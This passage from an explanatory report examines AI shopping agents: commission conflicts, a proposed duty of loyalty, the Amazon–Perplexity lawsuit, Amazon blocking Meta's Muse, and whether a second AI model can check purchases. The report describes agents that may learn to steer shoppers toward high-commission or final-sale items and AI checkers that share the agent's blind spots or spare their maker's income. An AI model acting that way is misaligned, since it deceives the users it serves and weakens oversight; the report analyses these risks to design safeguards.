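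A label can work even if few shoppers read it, which partly answers the more familiar objection that nobody reads disclosures. A shopper who overlooks "final sale" on an approval prompt is unlikely to study a label about how her agent weighs ratings, but journalists, rival companies and consumer groups will. A company that must publish how often its agent picks sponsored flights may fix the agent first. Other software could also read the label and warn the shopper. This argument is convincing for commissions, which embarrass companies, but less so for a preference for the first listing, which is unlikely to attract press coverage. A label about the agent in general also wouldn't show whether a particular item is final sale.

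### What would a loyal agent have to do?

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has explored building agents that put the user first. Its *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests a "duty of loyalty" that would require the company providing the agent to run it in the user's best interests. The duty would fall on the company because a program can't owe a duty itself.

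Many commercial agents are meant to increase sales. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, notes that the software company Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell", and that Mastercard reports 15% to 20% more shoppers going on to buy with its assistant than with ordinary search. Higher sales could mean that an agent misled shoppers or that it helped them find what they wanted, and a company that judges its agent by sales can't tell which.

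Suppose the seller of the $108 final-sale shoes pays the agent's maker a 10% commission, while the shop with the returnable $114 pair pays 2%. The maker earns $10.80 on the first pair and $2.28 on the second, so it makes $8.52 more when the agent picks the pair the shopper can't return. A loyal agent would choose as if neither shop paid a commission. Auditors could test this by shuffling the commissions among otherwise identical products and counting how often the agent's choice changed.

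An agent could learn to favour sellers that pay higher commissions even if its instructions never mention commissions, because its maker might train it on revenue or keep whichever version earns the most. A loyal maker would have to keep revenue out of training and the choice of version too. It could also charge every seller the same flat fee per sale, which removes the reason to prefer one product over another. But it would still earn nothing when the shopper buys nothing, which a loyal agent must sometimes recommend. The arrangement with the fewest conflicts of interest is for users to pay for the agent and sellers to pay nothing, but free agents such as Muse will be hard to compete with.

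An agent's maker might prefer to disclose its commissions and ask users to accept them. People do consent to conflicts of interest when they hire human agents, and a shopper may consider commissions a fair exchange for a free service. But disclosing them in a sentence in the terms of service would give her about as little control as an approval prompt she taps without reading.

An agent with no conflict of interest could still make mistakes, such as booking the same hotel room twice. Consumer Reports describes an "intermediary" model that also addresses this problem, in which the agent acts under its own identity, with permissions the user has granted, rather than logging in as her. The organisation running it would be her agent in the legal sense, and might owe her a duty to act with reasonable care. When the software uses her passwords instead, it is much less clear who is responsible for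 its mistakes.

A duty of loyalty is hard for individual shoppers to enforce. Few would sue over a $108 pair of shoes, and most would never learn that a commission had influenced the agent's choice. An auditor or a regulator therefore needs to look for patterns across many customers.

### The shop's agent or the shopper's own

*The Coasean Singularity?*, according to LaMontagne's article, distinguishes two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the shop, like rented shoes at a bowling alley. It is convenient and suits the place, but the shop decides what it is for. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, works across shops and follows her preferences.

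Alexa for Shopping is a "bowling-shoe" agent, meaning one supplied by the store, at least on Amazon's own site. It can draw on information that outsiders lack, which might include the shopper's past orders and returns, so it might know that she sent back the last two pairs of shoes she ordered in a standard width. But it may never show her a competitor's product, and she would have no way of telling. An agent she brings herself can compare Amazon with the shop that has the returnable pair, though it may know less about either shop.

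An agent that a shopper chooses herself may still not act in her interest. Muse works across shops, but it comes from Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. The shopper has chosen the company whose interests might compete with hers, and that choice has some value if she can switch to another agent.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A consumer can bring an agent to a shop only if the shop lets it in. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that the AI company Perplexity keep its agents out of Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued within days. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful, and Perplexity's reply that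 Amazon was bullying a competitor and threatening users' choice.

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if its customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

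The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as her tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind this ruling. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots from that computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon.

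Amazon had also argued that the ban protected consumers, because the Assistant might not find them the best price or product. Cooley reports that the court found this evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract, and was not convinced by Amazon's security concerns. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

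Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Neither side has won the case, because the August decision concerned only a temporary order and was based on the facts then available.

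The ruling is a narrow victory for shoppers. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in PYMNTS, *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker*, 2026). Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. That probably includes Muse, because its browser runs in Meta's cloud. The court also left Amazon free to enforce the terms of service its customers have agreed to.

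The court's reasoning is also in tension with Consumer Reports' intermediary model. If the agent is only a tool, that strengthens the shopper's claim to use it anywhere she may go herself, but weakens her claim that its maker acted for her and owes her loyalty. The ruling covers only the hacking laws, so a legislature could still give her both the right to use the agent and the right to its maker's loyalty.

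### Amazon against Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the agent. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. More broadly, Amazon's spokesperson said an agent should need a shop's consent, just as a food delivery app needs a restaurant's agreement before it takes orders for the restaurant.

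Meta had answered the point about login details at the launch, when it said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An independent auditor could check that claim. The complaint about identification is fair, and shoppers might benefit if agents identified themselves. A hotel that knew an agent was booking could ask about a second room booked for the same nights. But a shop that recognises agents could charge them more or show them text written to steer them. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes a workshop held with Stanford, where participants wanted protection against surveillance and shifting prices for this sort of reason.

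Consent is harder to settle, because no technical fix would satisfy a shop that doesn't want outside agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, which suggests that Muse's behaviour is not the whole reason. Perplexity's explanation to the court was that its own agent undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses*, likewise treats outside agents as a threat to that income. A financial motive doesn't refute a company's security argument, but it is a reason to have somebody else judge that argument.

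A customer who wants an agent to buy for her on Amazon can only use Amazon's own. She can still shop there herself or use Muse at other stores, but Amazon is hard to avoid. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website.

### Walmart opens the door partway

Walmart, which also sells advertising, lets approved agents buy within limits that customers set, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). So a large shop can ask agents to identify themselves without excluding them all. Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that Shopify has also welcomed Muse.

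Walmart still decides which agents to approve, and it doesn't always let the buyer's agent handle the whole purchase. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. The shopper might start with an agent that compares shops and finish with one that works for the seller. The first agent has to pass on any preferences it has recorded, such as avoiding final sales.

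### Can software check software?

A second AI model could review every purchase without getting tired. Checkers of this kind did well in Anthropic's experiment and in the permission study by Shimizu and colleagues, though on fairly easy cases. But a checker may share the agent's faults. Suppose the agent and its checker each miss 10% of misleading listings. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both run on the same model and tend to miss the same listings, the figure could be close to 10%.

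A checker may also serve its maker's interests. Meta makes Sentinel, which reviews what Muse does. Sentinel may be very good at stopping theft, but companies have little incentive to build a checker that flags their own sources of income.

Choosing a checker from another company helps with both problems. The checker should read the shop's page instead of the agent's summary and answer narrow questions, such as whether the buyer can return the item. To find out whether the agent passed over a better pair, it would have to search the shops again, and shops that block outside agents would block the checker too.

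The table shows how each kind of checker would deal with three problems a shopper could face with the $108 shoes.

| Who checks | The sale is final | The seller pays the agent's maker | The agent favours the first listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with access to the accounts | Misses it, because audits cover the agent in general | Finds the payment and can test its effect | Measures it, for one version |
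| Maker with a duty of loyalty | Helps if it has the agent ask first | Must not let the payment affect the choice | May miss it, since no conflict of interest is involved |
| Second AI model from another company | Catches it if the page mentions it | Misses it unless someone discloses it | May catch it, or may have the same habit |
| The shop | Knows, but wants the sale | Knows only about its own payments | Chooses the order, and may sell the first place |

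No single checker covers all three. The second model suits individual purchases, while an auditor suits faults that appear only across hundreds of them.

### Leaving an agent, or switching it off

Bartholomew and Becher would also let consumers take their preferences, histories and agent profiles to a competing company. The shopper might take her shoe size and a rule that the agent must ask her before buying anything on final sale. She then wouldn't have to answer dozens of questions again to teach a new agent what it may buy. She could also give two agents the same errand and compare the results.

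A copied profile can contain mistakes. If the old agent learned from purchases the consumer approved out of habit, the new one will start with the same wrong assumptions about her tastes. Bartholomew and Becher themselves worry that an agent trained on past purchases could keep a person's tastes from changing. She would need to be able to read and edit the profile before moving it.

The proposed off button would let people stop automation for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott. Nobody would need access to the agent's inner workings, but for the button to work, it would have to cancel permissions already granted, including any signed mandate to buy once a price falls, and block every route to payment. It also depends on the shopper remembering to use it. Someone boycotting a brand has probably thought about the purchase, but someone who never considered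 the returns policy won't switch the agent off because of it.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Compliance costs burden small firms most. If an audit cost $200,000, a company with 10 million users would pay two cents per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users would pay $10 per user. A strict audit rule could therefore drive out a small agent that charges its users and takes nothing from sellers, leaving the market to Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Shops' lists of approved agents could have the same effect if they include only well-known companies.

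Lawmakers could scale the duties to an agent's size, or fund a public set of tests that any company could run cheaply. Portability works against large firms more directly, because it makes it easier for rivals to win their customers. Leaving the market alone also has risks. Shahidi expects the choices companies and regulators are making now to be hard to reverse once defaults are set, and the companies best placed to set those defaults are already large.

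Bartholomew and Becher want any law on shopping agents to expire after a set period unless legislators renew it, so that a rule written for 2026's agents doesn't stay in force after those agents are gone. But as each deadline approaches, a large company can lobby against renewing a rule that works, while shoppers who never noticed what it saved them have little reason to defend it.
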